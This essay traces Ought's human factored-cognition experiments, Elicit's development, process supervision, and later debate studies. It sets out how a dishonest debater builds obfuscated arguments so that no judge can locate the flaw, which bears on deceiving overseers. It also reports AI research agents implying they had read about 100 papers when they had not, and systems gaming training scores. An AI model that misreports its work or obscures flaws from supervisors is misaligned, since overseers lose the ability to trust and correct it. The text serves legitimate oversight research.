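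The review itself makes this less convincing. Vishnevetsky's (2013) review of *The East*, a film in which a private agent infiltrates an anarchist group, calls one member a "Stanford-trained former aid worker". That phrase is well under 50 characters. It doesn't settle the age of the others, but it would have given a judge a strong reason to doubt the claim. Ought also listed poorly chosen rebuttals as a cause in two of the three trees where ambiguous or figurative language was a problem. So part of the difficulty was that the second expert hadn't picked the best passage, which practice could improve.

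The other example shows judges missing a gap in the reasoning. The root claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Four subclaims supported it:

- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
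- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

Each subclaim mentions part of the root claim, and together they seem to cover all of it. But only one is about the reviewer's excitement, and it doesn't mention politics. According to Ought, the reviewer was excited to see the film's artistic treatment of history spread. The judges had been told to assume that the subclaims were true, and they connected the excitement to politics themselves.

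The second expert, who was on the honest side, knew what was wrong with the argument, but the rules left no way to say it. Pointing out that no subclaim covered what pleased the reviewer would have taken a sentence of the expert's own, because the review was written before the argument and could not contain a criticism of it. This differs from the obfuscated arguments that caused problems in OpenAI's debate experiments, in which neither side knows where the flaw is.

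Ought didn't name the film, but its description closely matches Ebert's 1994 review of *To Live*, Zhang Yimou's film about a Chinese family from the 1940s to the Cultural Revolution. Ebert ends by saying it is exciting to see such films emerge from China, because they are "history being written, celebrated, and mourned". He also describes the director as someone who "stands apart from all the political currents". If this is the right review, that phrase would have been a fair rebuttal to a claim about the film's political statement. But it wouldn't have shown the judge what Ebert was glad about, so Ought's point about missing evidence holds.

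Ought's remedy was to let the second expert make claims too, each with its own supporting quotations and rebuttal. This would probably have caught the error in the Chinese example. But a claim, unlike a quotation, can be false, so when the second expert is the dishonest one, somebody has to check the rebuttals too, which makes the trees larger again. Ought also wanted to make each step simpler, which also means larger trees. It conceded that judges in this experiment still had to weigh fine points of phrasing, although factored cognition is meant to give each person an easy task.

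### True claims that failed

Ought attributed six of the 12 false negatives partly to ambiguous or indirect evidence. A reviewer can show that a film is good, or avant-garde, by describing its scenes for two paragraphs without using the word. Ought's example was a paragraph about a woman named Ruth who puts up with one indignity after another until she snaps. The paragraph as a whole is favorable to the film, but no single sentence gives much evidence of how good the film is. Ought thought larger trees would help with such cases.

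Here too the full review offers more than the example suggests. The paragraph comes from Seitz (2017), a review of *I Don't Feel at Home in This World Anymore*. Two paragraphs later, Seitz writes that the film is "worth seeing" and explains why. Ought's discussion doesn't give the root claim of that tree. If the claim was that the reviewer recommends the film, that quotation would have supported it without a larger tree, but the claim may have been about something else.

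The people who built the trees also made plain mistakes, which by Ought's count contributed substantially to 8 of the 12 false negatives. In some trees the evidence could have been clearer, and in others the claim was vague or a subclaim was more specific than the argument required. Under the weakest-step rule, one badly worded subclaim in a tree of four or five steps can cause a true claim to be rejected even if the rest of the tree supports it well.

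Ought listed three of the false positives as cases where the root claim was "not necessarily false", and five of the false negatives as cases where its truth was ambiguous. So in 8 of the 21 trees that Ought examined as errors, it was unclear whether the judges had erred. Ought had relied on one expert who was at least 90% sure whether each claim was true, and for these claims that confidence was misplaced. Leaving out the three doubtful false positives would raise precision at those settings from 0.60 to about 0.7. Ought proposed that several people should review each root claim before anyone builds a tree for it, which would have taken little work for 51 sentences.

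### Flaws in the design

In an appendix, the authors listed most of the remaining weaknesses and asked readers to interpret the results cautiously. Several concern the claims. Ought's own employees wrote the claims and the trees, knowing what the experiment was for, and the same person wrote both a claim and the argument for it. Their instructions were to choose claims that a depth-2 tree could support best. The claims also had to stay close to the text, since a small tree has no room for a long chain of inference. The method may do worse with claims that nobody picked to suit it. Ought offered the mixed results as some evidence that the claims weren't unusually convenient, which is reasonable, but the results are equally compatible with convenient claims and a weak method. A better design would have one person write the claims and another, who had no say in them, build the trees.

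Experts may also have argued less well for false claims than for true ones, which would have made their false claims easier for the judges to spot than a capable liar's. The album-review games gave the malicious expert many advantages for this reason. In this experiment, authors who wanted to know whether the method worked had to write the most misleading case possible, and nobody checked how well they did it.

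The judges' isolation was also incomplete. Many participants rated more than one step of the same tree, so they may have used what they learned from one step to judge another. This was hard to avoid, because a tree needed more than 50 judgments across the three depths, and the whole pool had only a little over 60 people in the autumn, according to *Progress update October 2019* (2019). Ought scheduled people away from trees they had already seen where it could, and never showed anyone both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of a tree. It also asked participants whether they had been influenced by other steps and threw out their judgments if they said yes, but this works only for influence that people notice. Such influence could help or hurt accuracy. Its main effect is to make it less clear what the experiment measured, since a judge who remembers three other steps no longer lacks the full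 context.

Ought also changed the instructions to judges slightly while it was collecting data, but thought the changes made no meaningful difference. It took the judges' wide disagreement as a sign that the task itself was unclear, and suggested starting again with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. That would show whether the problem was the procedure or instructions, in which case judges would still disagree widely, or the ambiguity of film reviews, since two careful readers can honestly differ about the same 400 characters.

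The gain from depth 1 to depth 2 matters most for the factored cognition hypothesis, and the experiment leaves it open. With each depth at its own best settings, the two differed by one to three trees out of 49. No clear gain appeared even though the design favoured depth 2 in three ways. Ought chose claims to suit depth 2, and the settings were fitted to more judgments there than at the other depths. Depth-2 judges who rated the root claim could also see up to 600 characters, while depth-1 judges saw at most 400, so some of depth 2's advantage may come from the extra text, though part of that text was standard wording that carried no information.

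Ought wrote that its results don't show whether depth 1 and depth 2 differ significantly, and that a difference may emerge only with deeper trees. It hoped to show one day that a depth-5 tree could reliably settle a larger set of claims, that the method could handle whole collections of books, and that newcomers could check an expert's argument in a field they knew nothing about. The experiments had shown only that people who each see a fragment can sometimes spot a bad step in a short argument. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on AI alignment, commented under Evans's post that the experiments "do not seem very conclusive" and asked whether Ought had ever followed them up. Ought had not published a follow-up, and a test that could separate depth 1 from depth 2 would have needed far more than 49 trees.

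## 2020 to today: from experiments to the research tool Elicit

Ought ended its experiments on factored evaluation at the end of 2019, according to its announcement of Elicit, and published the film-review results in January 2020. Elicit began as a tool for forecasters and later became an assistant for reading scientific papers. In 2023 it split off from Ought as a company. Ought still exists as a nonprofit, but most of its staff moved to the company.

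Ought's earlier plans had given little sign of this change. In October 2019 it expected to spend the coming months on single-layer trees. Its engineers were building Mosaic2, a version of its web app that would let teams set up factored generation, factored evaluation or debate without writing new software each time. Ought hoped to launch Mosaic2 soon and was looking for someone to lead the engineers. In the article on film reviews, it still proposed larger trees and better instructions for judges.

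Around 2023, Wei Dai commented on the post in which Evans shared those results, asking for the story behind this and what it implied for alignment schemes that rely on factored cognition. His was the only comment, and by September 2025 nobody had replied. Ought has explained several times why it built Elicit but has said much less about why it ended the experiments.

### The tests with GPT-2

Ought had always meant language models to take over the participants' work. In 2019 it planned to eventually automate all the steps, which were splitting the questions, writing the experts' answers and judging them. Saunders led several small projects with GPT-2 to estimate when this might be possible and to keep the research with people in line with what machine learning would need.

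In the first project, GPT-2 split questions into parts to look up on Google and got about 30% of the questions right. They came from Complex Web Questions, a collection of questions that each take several look-ups to answer. For example, finding which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date requires finding out where he studied, looking up when each school was founded and comparing the dates. Ought didn't report how often a search for the whole question would have found the answer, so it is hard to tell how much the splitting helped.

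Ought collected its own questions for the second project. They were estimation puzzles, such as how many cells are in an adult frog of a certain tiny species. A human demonstrator would divide the frog's volume by a cell's volume. GPT-2 could learn from such demonstrations only when Ought wrote them in a strict format, with a formal version of the question, the quantities to find and the formula that combines them. The 15% match with human steps on examples GPT-2 had not trained on is a harsh measure, because dividing the frog's mass by a cell's mass would be just as sensible and might still count as a miss.

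Ought also wanted to know how many demonstrations a better model would need. Researchers had found in 2017 that a model's error tends to fall as a power of the number of examples. If the error with n examples is c × n<sup>−a</sup>, halving it takes

k = 2<sup>1/a</sup>

times as many examples, however many there were to begin with. If k were 10, for example, cutting the error to a quarter would take 100 times the data. Ought found the same pattern on its decomposition tasks and used estimates of k to choose the format for the puzzles. Such estimates matter a great deal when people have to write every example by hand.

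On these results, GPT-2 could not have replaced the participants in late 2019. It failed on 70% of factual look-up questions, and judging whether a quotation from a review supported a claim was much harder.

### From forecasts to literature reviews

In 2020 Ought worked on judgmental forecasting, in which people estimate the probability of future events without relying on a statistical model alone. It built Ergo, a Python library for combining these judgments with computer models. The first version of Elicit let forecasters draw probability distributions, track how their beliefs changed, work on forecasts together and get alerts when a forecast changed. Ought hoped to gradually automate more of a forecaster's reasoning, using the forecaster's corrections to keep it close to how that person wanted to think.

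Byun explained the choice of forecasting in Latent Space's *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, a 2024 podcast interview with her and Stuhlmüller. They had asked which kinds of reasoning would change the world most if AI could do them on a large scale. They first thought of literature reviews but assumed many other people would build tools for those. So they turned to geopolitical questions, such as whether China would invade Taiwan, and tried to help people turn vague beliefs into probabilities.

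After a few months they concluded that most people got stuck earlier, on learning enough about a question to forecast it. A better way of drawing a probability curve doesn't help someone who knows little about Taiwan's defences. Ought's staff gave the same reason in August 2022 for having dropped Ergo, saying that for many questions the bottleneck was the research and reasoning behind a forecast. They left the code free for anyone to use, and offered a few hours of advice to anyone who built a successor that attracted about five regular users.

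OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, and its general abilities persuaded Ought to build a general research assistant. Staff spent some months with researchers, looking for tasks that mattered to them and that a model could already do, such as finding experts in a field or suggesting research questions. Meanwhile, people were signing up on a web page with almost no information about the product. Asked on a form why they had come, most answered that they needed help with literature reviews. Byun recalled that the team had not wanted to work on this because it sounded so hard.

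She said the decision to build a product came at the start of 2021. She probably meant the research assistant, since forecasters could already use the earlier Elicit. During 2021 Ought combined several language model tasks, including search, summarization and classification, into one procedure for reviewing scientific papers. According to Ought, about 1,500 people a month used it. By August 2022 about 10,000 people a month were using it.

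### Reasons given before and after

Ought's explanations come from different years, and only the earliest dates from before the experiments ended.

| When | Reason |
|---|---|
| 2019 | People do the work only until machine learning is advanced enough to do it |
| 2020 | Ought wants to automate the open-ended reasoning in forecasting |
| Late 2021 | Language models can now do what participants did, and a real application narrows the gap between research assumptions and use |
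| 2022 | A product gives faster feedback, the team likes building things, and testing good reasoning takes users who care about it |
| 2024 | Somebody else has to turn published research into a product, so building one is a more direct way to affect people's lives |

People most often associate the change with the reason from 2021, which explains well why Ought never went back to human participants. Stuhlmüller told Latent Space that if the right models had existed in 2017, Ought could have run the same experiments on them. But GPT-3 came out about half a year after the experiments ended, so it can't be why they ended.

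Ought may have stopped its experiments because it expected better models soon. Byun recalled nagging Stuhlmüller for wasting his time on GPT-2, which she considered a toy, and admitted that he had been right. Her account shows that he took language models seriously early on, but neither of them said that this was why the experiments ended.

The difficulty of the experiments is another likely reason for the change, though this is an inference, as Ought never gave it as a reason. At the end of 2019 Ought was paying for more than 150 hours of work a week, some trees had failed to finish, and a clear answer about film reviews would have taken many times the 49 trees it had. This would have been a good moment to change for anyone who also wanted to build something useful. Both founders of Elicit were, in Byun's words, "product people at heart", and she had wanted to start a company of her own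 before she joined Ought.

There is less evidence that Ought had concluded factored cognition doesn't work. A co-founder wrote in late 2021 that Elicit was the natural continuation of the experiments with people, and Ought later published tests of decomposition with language models. It would have been strange for Ought to rebuild itself around an idea it thought it had refuted. There is also no sign that a donor asked for the change. Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to Ought in January 2020, just after the experiments had ended, and its published reasons for the grant did not mention that they had ended.

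### Process supervision

What connected Elicit to the old agenda, in Ought's account, was process supervision. Its opposite is end-to-end training, in which developers train the whole system at once towards a score for its final result. Ought argued in 2022 for process supervision as follows:

1. For many important questions nobody can score the result in time to train on it. Long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research are examples. If developers can train only on results, AI will improve faster at things that are easy to score, such as persuading people to click, than at planning.
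2. A powerful system that trains on a score has a reason to game it. When people check the steps, the system has less room to do so.
3. Once either design is entrenched, developers will find it hard to leave, and this is truer of training on results.
4. Nobody yet knew which design the most powerful systems would use, so it was worth pushing for process supervision at once.

The first two steps restate the problem of the surgeon and the patient. The last two are about the industry, and they gave Ought a reason to build a product. Ought wanted to show that a tool built from steps people could understand could work well enough for other developers to copy it, whether or not they cared about safety.

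Elicit resembles the experiments in that it answers a question from the scientific literature by splitting the work into subtasks, such as suggesting subquestions, finding relevant papers, answering a subquestion from one paper's abstract and combining the answers. The model that reads one abstract is in much the same position as a participant in a workspace. Brady's example of the double-blind study came from a discussion of how Elicit might work.

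In Ought's experiments, judges had to choose between an honest answer and one that a malicious expert had designed to fool them, because the donors' question was about supervising systems that might deceive. Nobody plays the malicious expert in Elicit. Ought checked it by asking users to mark wrong answers and by paying contractors to test it, which can catch ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong number of participants in a trial. Even if Elicit were very accurate, that wouldn't show whether a weak judge can avoid being fooled by a capable liar.

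The steps also depend on models that Ought didn't train. In August 2022 a reader asked whether the parts of such a system could have the wrong goals, and added that if keeping a part small made it safe, the same approach should work on the whole system. Ought's staff replied that a small model with a narrow task has less room to hide extensive knowledge from its supervisors, and that it is easier to check whether it does what it should. They compared this with interpretability research, which examines the inside of a trained model to work out what it has learned. Ought wanted instead to build the system from parts whose jobs were known from the start. The staff conceded that they could not avoid end-to-end training altogether, but argued that any reduction would help.

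This answer is weaker for a tool that uses large general-purpose models. Elicit can limit a model to one paragraph, but the model can still use everything it learned in training, just as a participant limited to 650 characters could still use a lifetime's knowledge of language. Limiting how much of the task the model sees does make its step easier to check.

Another reader objected that human brains seem to learn mostly from outcomes and are fairly hard to understand too. That is true of a single person, but institutions often supervise people by process anyway, as when an auditor asks an accountant for receipts.

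### Whether Elicit had anything to do with safety

In late 2021, someone on an AI safety forum wrote that they were confused because Ought had received early endorsements for testing Christiano's ideas about factored cognition, but Elicit, though it seemed really cool, didn't feel closely related to alignment. An Ought co-founder replied with two connections. First, Elicit was a bet that systems built from understandable subtasks can keep up with systems trained end to end, which matters if the subtask-based systems are safer. Second, Elicit would make AI more useful for research on AI policy and other questions without quick feedback, so that people would have better advice as AI became more powerful.

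The first connection is the stronger one. Safer methods are of little use if they make systems much worse, and paying customers who can switch to a rival are a tougher test of quality than SAT passages. The second connection doesn't need factored cognition, because any good research tool would serve the same purpose, whoever built it and however it worked.

A person outside Ought offered a different defence. Engineers calculate stresses with finite element analysis, which cuts a structure into small pieces, and it works very well although they constantly violate its assumptions. Building something real might likewise show which worries about alignment are overblown and which ones people have overlooked. The comparison is helpful for problems that show up in use, such as a bridge that bends too far, but alignment researchers worry most about a system whose wrong answers look right.

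When someone asked in 2022 why Ought didn't work directly on alignment, its staff said that different teams should try different approaches and that theirs was unusually well suited to building a product. Their method required people to endorse each step of reasoning, so they needed users with hard problems who cared whether the steps were good. They said they probably wouldn't have built a product if they had been working on a more theoretical problem.

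The other main objection was that better reasoning tools help everyone, including people who are making AI more powerful. A reader of Ought's 2022 plan worried about less careful and less altruistic users, and suggested putting less weight on a widely used product and more on designing safe systems. Ought answered that it expected three effects:

- more and better thinking about how to reduce catastrophic risks;
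- a shift in machine learning towards designs that are easier to align;
- some contribution to AI capabilities.

Ought expected the first two to outweigh the third. It argued that if Elicit became useful enough to speed up AI research noticeably, Elicit would also have to be very useful for safety research. It also said Elicit was unlikely to advance AI capabilities much compared with organisations working on them full time.

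The last point is reasonable. The argument before it assumes that safety researchers benefit in proportion, which depends on who uses the tool and in what numbers. Ought admitted that it wasn't yet supporting safety research very well but said it was moving in that direction. It also said it monitored use and favoured more altruistic people when deciding whom to work with. A year later, in its funding announcement, Elicit named OpenAI as one of the companies whose researchers used the tool.

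Ought answered in part that, as a nonprofit, it had no obligation to make a commercially successful product and would pursue one only as far as that helped reasoning. It promised to study Elicit's effects and to change its plans if the harms outweighed the benefits. In September 2023 most of the team moved to an organisation with investors.

### The sale to a new company

The new Elicit is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business that also commits itself to a public purpose. Ought (2023) explained that three of its directors decided to sell the new company the intellectual property: Evans, Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher known for his work on existential risk. They had no conflicts of interest in the new company, took advice from nonprofit lawyers and used an independent valuation. Ought received a stake in Elicit in return.

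The directors said that the sale would let Elicit raise money and grow, which would serve Ought's mission, and that the stake made it a prudent financial decision for Ought. Two of the three directors, Evans and Christiano, perhaps had the most reason to want the old research programme back, but they agreed to let the staff leave. Evans had worked on the experiments, and Christiano had proposed the idea behind them and given at least $900,000. The directors did not publish the price or the size of the stake in their announcement.

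Donations had paid for Elicit until then. Ought had announced $3.8 million in donations in February 2020. At its 2019 spending of around $1 million a year, this would have lasted until late 2023, almost exactly when Elicit left. Ought's spending had probably risen well before then, though, because by 2022 it was hiring for nearly every kind of role and running a service for thousands of people. That year it was also trying out donations from the researchers who used Elicit, and considering commercial offshoots, such as a service that would let organisations run Elicit on their own documents.

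Elicit announced $9 million in seed funding (a young company's first substantial investment) as it left Ought. Fifty Years, a fund that invests in companies built on new science, led the round. The venture capital firm Basis Set also took part, and its *Elicit* gives 2023 as the year it invested. The other investors included Illusian, Mythos and several individuals, among them Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Thomas Ebeling, a former chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

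Fifty Years, one of these investors, hoped Elicit would take a person from a first question through a literature review and a meta-analysis to fully designed experiments. It thought one person might then do in a few hours what takes a team many months, which would radically speed up scientific discovery. Open Philanthropy had hoped in 2018 to learn how to supervise machines, and Ought's critics in 2022 worried about this kind of speed. Faster research and better supervision can go together, since a scientist who relies on a fast tool also needs to check its work. But the investors would profit from a tool that scientists bought whether or not it taught anybody how to supervise a deceptive system.

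Four months after launch, Elicit had annualized revenue of over $1 million, according to the hosts of Latent Space. It raised $22 million at a valuation of $100 million in its next funding round, led by Spark Capital and Footwork. At the time, Elicit had more than 400,000 monthly users, twice as many as in September 2023, and planned to expand from academic research to decisions in business and government.

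### Elicit and Ought in 2026

By June 2026 Elicit was working with seven of the 20 largest life-science companies, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, another podcast interview with Stuhlmüller and Byun. Early in drug development, scientists use Elicit to rank thousands of genes as possible targets. Later, commercial teams use it to gather evidence for regulators and for the insurers and health services that pay for drugs.

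Elicit's staff began rebuilding the product around agents in spring 2025. Agents are models that carry out long tasks with little step-by-step instruction, which made process supervision harder. Stuhlmüller described asking several research agents, including Claude and ChatGPT, to go through about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. He then asked how many they had analysed, and got the reply that they hadn't done all 100. He attributed this to developers training models on their outputs, since a confident report on 100 papers looks the same whether or not the agent read them. This was an informal trial by someone with a competing product to sell, but it is a clear example of the failure Ought had warned about.

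In Elicit, the agent instead writes a short program in a language the company designed. The program might call for screening every paper and then extracting certain data from each, and ordinary software makes sure that each step happens. Byun said that document number 9,999 therefore goes through the same process as number five. A model can still misread a paper, just as a judge in the film-review experiment could misread a quotation.

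Stuhlmüller no longer sounded sure of the general case. He joked that he and his colleagues had been "young and naive" when they decided it was better to know that a system was right for the right reasons. He thought the justification had largely held up, but he considered it an open question whether to check the process or find better ways to check results. The fourth step of Ought's 2022 argument has not gone as Ought hoped. Stuhlmüller took it for granted that all the leading models now learn from outcomes, and he guessed that their developers put little work into judging whether a model's process was good. But he saw those companies starting to add fixed workflows around their models, as Elicit does.

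He and Byun had also changed their minds about how to check a process. In about 2021, Ought had built the Interactive Composition Explorer, or ICE, to show every step in a chain of language model calls, and had written a tutorial for it. Ought's *Elicit* describes ICE as a way to show others how to build similar tools. Byun said that using it had taught them that reading through all the steps in order is a slow way to find errors and doesn't work for very long records. It is often better to change an input and see whether the conclusion changes as it should, or to look for contradictions. In the film-review experiment, by contrast, Ought had people rate every step of every argument.

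Stuhlmüller still considered the process indispensable for one kind of question. If a scientist asks whether any published paper refutes a claim and the system answers no, that answer alone gives the scientist nothing to check. The scientist has to know where the system looked and whether it would have found such a paper if one existed.

Elicit launched its Research Agent in August 2026 and Routines, which look for new evidence and update earlier work, on 30 September. That autumn, its homepage listed 138 million searchable papers, and Elicit claimed that over 5 million researchers trusted it. The user figure probably counts everyone who has ever signed up, so it isn't comparable with the earlier monthly figures. The company also calls its product the most accurate AI for scientific research. Part of the support for its claims comes from its own tests, including a benchmark of drug-development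 decisions that it designed and on which its agent came first.

Elicit's newest features do almost the opposite of what Ought's workspaces did. Ought kept its participants apart so that each would have to write down whatever the next one needed. *AI-powered research is now multiplayer* (Mohanty and Annamalai, 2026) describes features for customers who want to lose as little context as possible, including sessions in which several researchers and an AI agent work from the same context, and shared projects that keep a team's earlier evidence and analysis at hand. The Skills feature keeps something of the old purpose, because it lets an expert write down how they do a piece of research for colleagues to reuse.

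Ought now consists mostly of a website and shares in Elicit. Its directors expected it to do very little for some years after the sale, but said it might resume its activities if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors. In September 2026 Ought still described itself on its homepage as a research lab and invited donations for work on AI alignment, and its list of latest updates did not mention the sale. At the $100 million valuation, each percentage point of Elicit that Ought owned would have been worth $1 million on paper, about as much as Ought spent in a year while running the experiments. It can't spend that money until it sells shares or Elicit pays out profits.

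## Since 2020: what later studies found about decomposition

Ought's experiments with people left the factored cognition hypothesis undecided, and other researchers did most of the later testing. Their studies bear on three claims: that dividing a task lets a group get more right than its members would alone, that it makes the work easier to check, and that a divided system stays safe even if one of the workers is trying to deceive the others. Evidence for one claim need not support the others. For example, a thousand clerks who each do one line of a long calculation may make fewer mistakes than one tired clerk, but a single dishonest clerk can still ruin the total if nobody rechecks the lines.

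### OpenAI's debates about physics

While Ought was running its album-review games in 2019, a team at OpenAI was testing debate with human participants. The two projects were linked through Christiano, who worked on the OpenAI experiments and sat on Ought's board, and Saunders, who later built the web interface for the debates.

The OpenAI team began with free-form debates, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup*. Two people took turns making statements of up to 350 characters, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one, and workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk read the transcript and chose an answer. The team planned to compare these judges with people who had seen no arguments, and with people who had seen a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers rushed, and the team then brought in very capable, motivated judges who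 could question the debaters. The debates were still unreliable after about an hour of a judge's time, because the dishonest debater would ignore questions, pretend not to understand them, or keep repeating the most persuasive part of the argument.

After this, the team replaced the statistical comparison with a target that judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes of reading. A target that high is quicker to test than a small average advantage, because a few failures are enough to show that the rules need changing.

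The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. This was a harder test than Ought's album reviews because the judges lacked the concepts, not just a piece of text.

To stop the dishonest debater from dodging, the team gave debates a strict format. Each side supported its position with two to four short claims, in 250 characters altogether, and objected to the other side's claims. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and this repeated until the judge had only a narrow dispute to settle. This is close to Ought's Most Interesting Branch rule.

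Short claims turned out to be ambiguous, which gave the dishonest debater a new way to avoid refutation. In one debate about an iceberg with air inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The ice alone does displace more water, but that doesn't make the water spill. An increase in the water displaced by the ice and air together would make it spill, but that total doesn't increase. The debater used "the iceberg" in whichever sense defended the step being challenged.

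Barnes and colleagues addressed this with cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know which claim is now in dispute, so it can't choose whichever meaning is convenient. Because people can't be copied, one version also put the question to the opponent's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. Their side could lose if the two answers didn't match. In Ought's terms, the teammate was a worker who lacked the full context, which in this case helped the judge.

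### Flaws that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update* how a dishonest debater can often produce an obfuscated argument, in which neither side can locate the flaw. Cross-examination did not help with these arguments.

Their example from formal logic shows how to build one. Suppose someone wants to defend a false claim F:

1. Pick a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and that neither side can settle. Claim that A is true, and that A implies F.
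2. If A is false, the first of these claims is wrong. If A is true, the second is. Exactly one is wrong, but nobody knows which.
3. Defend each of the two claims in the same way, using a new uncertain statement for each. There are now four claims, and still only one of them is false.

Each further level doubles the number of claims, so after ten levels there are 1,024, and one is false. A judge who checks only one claim will almost certainly find it correct.

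The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and is about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then repeats this step many times. The honest debater can reply only that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano found that they could do this for every physics question they were studying.

Rejecting long arguments would not solve the problem, because honest arguments can look the same. For two of the physics questions, Barnes and Christiano laid out the honest case as a tree of claims. Each tree already had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out, and an error in any one of many claims could have undermined the whole argument. At the bottom of the trees, the two sides' estimates sometimes differed only slightly, such as nearly 100% against 96%. The judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to side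 with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought that was probably unreasonable to expect.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a flaw or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believed many important decisions have no such justification. An expert often has good reason to be 90% sure of something but can't write out a case that a layperson could check step by step, because part of that confidence comes from long experience.

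The problem also affects iterated amplification, where the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a set of subquestions that includes some the model can't answer. Nobody can reliably tell the resulting tree from a sound one without going through all of it.

For Ought's hypothesis, this means that splitting a problem into steps a layperson understands may not be enough for the judge to check the answer. The evidence is limited, though. The team constructed the arguments itself, and Barnes told a reader that nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. She also thought models might be better than people at cheating this way.

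In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, a new form of debate in which one side splits a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, so the honest side no longer has to find the exact flaw. They proved that the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only if the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. The result covers Barnes and Christiano's robust arguments better than their fragile ones.

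### Arguments about long stories

Other researchers returned to reading comprehension, with more participants and proper comparison groups. They used QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories. Their judges saw a whole exchange, so the studies tested opposing arguments rather than factored cognition in Ought's sense. The results still bear on whether a written argument helps someone who hasn't read the source, a question Ought left open.

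In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. The writers could use up to 500 characters for the argument and add one to three quotations. They earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer, so those with a wrong answer had a reason to mislead. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story and received either no help, the quotations for both answers, or the quotations and the arguments.

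Judges did worst with no help and best with the quotations alone. The arguments did not measurably help. A quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments, but those judges were about as accurate as the rest.

The writers had not been able to respond to each other, so in a second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments. They also kept only the best 16 of 32 judges and gave them five minutes for each judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with quotations alone, 72.8% with arguments as well, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the pay to reward judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, the arguments again made no reliable difference.

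These judges, unlike Ought's, could look at the story. With five minutes and a few well-chosen quotations, many may have found the answer themselves, leaving less room for the arguments to help.

Two years later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, removed the story altogether and found a large effect. Their debaters were language models that could read the story. Over three rounds, each model argued for its answer in up to 150 words a turn, and software marked which of its quotations really came from the text. As a comparison, other judges consulted a single model that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Both the human judges and the model judges did best with two debaters:

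| Help for the judge | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% right | 48% right |
| One adviser | 78% right | 54% right |
| Two debaters | 88% right | 76% right |

The human result is close to the 89% that people with the full text scored in earlier research. It comes from 953 judgments by 21 people, whom the researchers selected from 30 after a training phase for agreeing with the other judges and explaining their decisions well. The researchers made this selection without using the right answers, which would be unavailable in real supervision.

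Khan and colleagues found, with some surprise, that letting judges ask questions during the debate did not improve their accuracy. Ought had built its album-review games around judges' questions and dropped them for the film reviews. Judges did better as the debaters became more persuasive, but worse as a lone adviser became more persuasive. When human judges of a debate chose the wrong answer, it was usually because the case for the right one was weak, mostly due to badly chosen quotations. Ought had found the same weakness in some of its film-review rebuttals.

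The 28-point gain over no help overstates the effect of the arguments, because some of it must come from giving people parts of a story they had never seen. The human comparison didn't include a group that saw only quotations, the condition in which Parrish and colleagues' judges did best. The 10-point lead over a single adviser is better evidence for debate, although an adviser who is wrong half the time is a weak competitor.

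*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Salman Rahman and colleagues, extended the comparison to people with strong opinions. Judges assessed factual claims about COVID-19 with help from either two debating models or one adviser, and debate improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points overall. It helped people with mainstream views more than it helped sceptics, which is awkward for a method meant to correct a judge's mistakes.

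### Do people divide problems badly?

Researchers on crowd work, in which online workers do small paid tasks, had studied decomposition for years before Ought's experiments. In 2010, Michael Bernstein and colleagues built a word processor in which some workers marked passages to shorten, others rewrote them, and others voted on the rewrites. This works well when the stages are clear in advance. *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), by Daniela Retelny, Bernstein and Melissa Valentine, argued that complex work is different because people find out what it requires by doing it. The researchers followed 22 workers in six teams building websites with a fixed workflow. The workflows helped the teams coordinate but often kept them from changing the plan when they needed to. Ought's participants could add subquestions as they went along, so its trees were more flexible, but someone at the bottom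 of a tree who noticed that the question was wrong had few ways to say so.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made a broader objection in August 2022, in a post he called a rant. He argued mainly from workplace experience, writing that anyone who has worked at a technology company with more than a dozen people knows that humans don't split up problems well. He also cited the poor results of Ought's relay games as evidence.

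The relay games support this only weakly because Ought had no comparison group of programmers working alone. The argument from companies deserves more attention because it is based on far more experience than any experiment.

One reader replied that groups clearly do things no individual could, and that the gains often come from dividing the work. Companies are inefficient but still build aircraft, so the dispute is partly about what it means to split a problem "well". Iterated amplification needs only a small gain from a large team, but a safer method needs a much larger gain to compete with ordinary training.

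Wei Dai, himself sceptical of such schemes, replied differently. Economists attribute much of the inefficiency of organisations to conflicting interests. Employees hide information and claim credit, and managers protect their position. A tree made of copies of one person would not have these conflicts, and its labour would be almost free, so we may learn little about it from the failures of companies.

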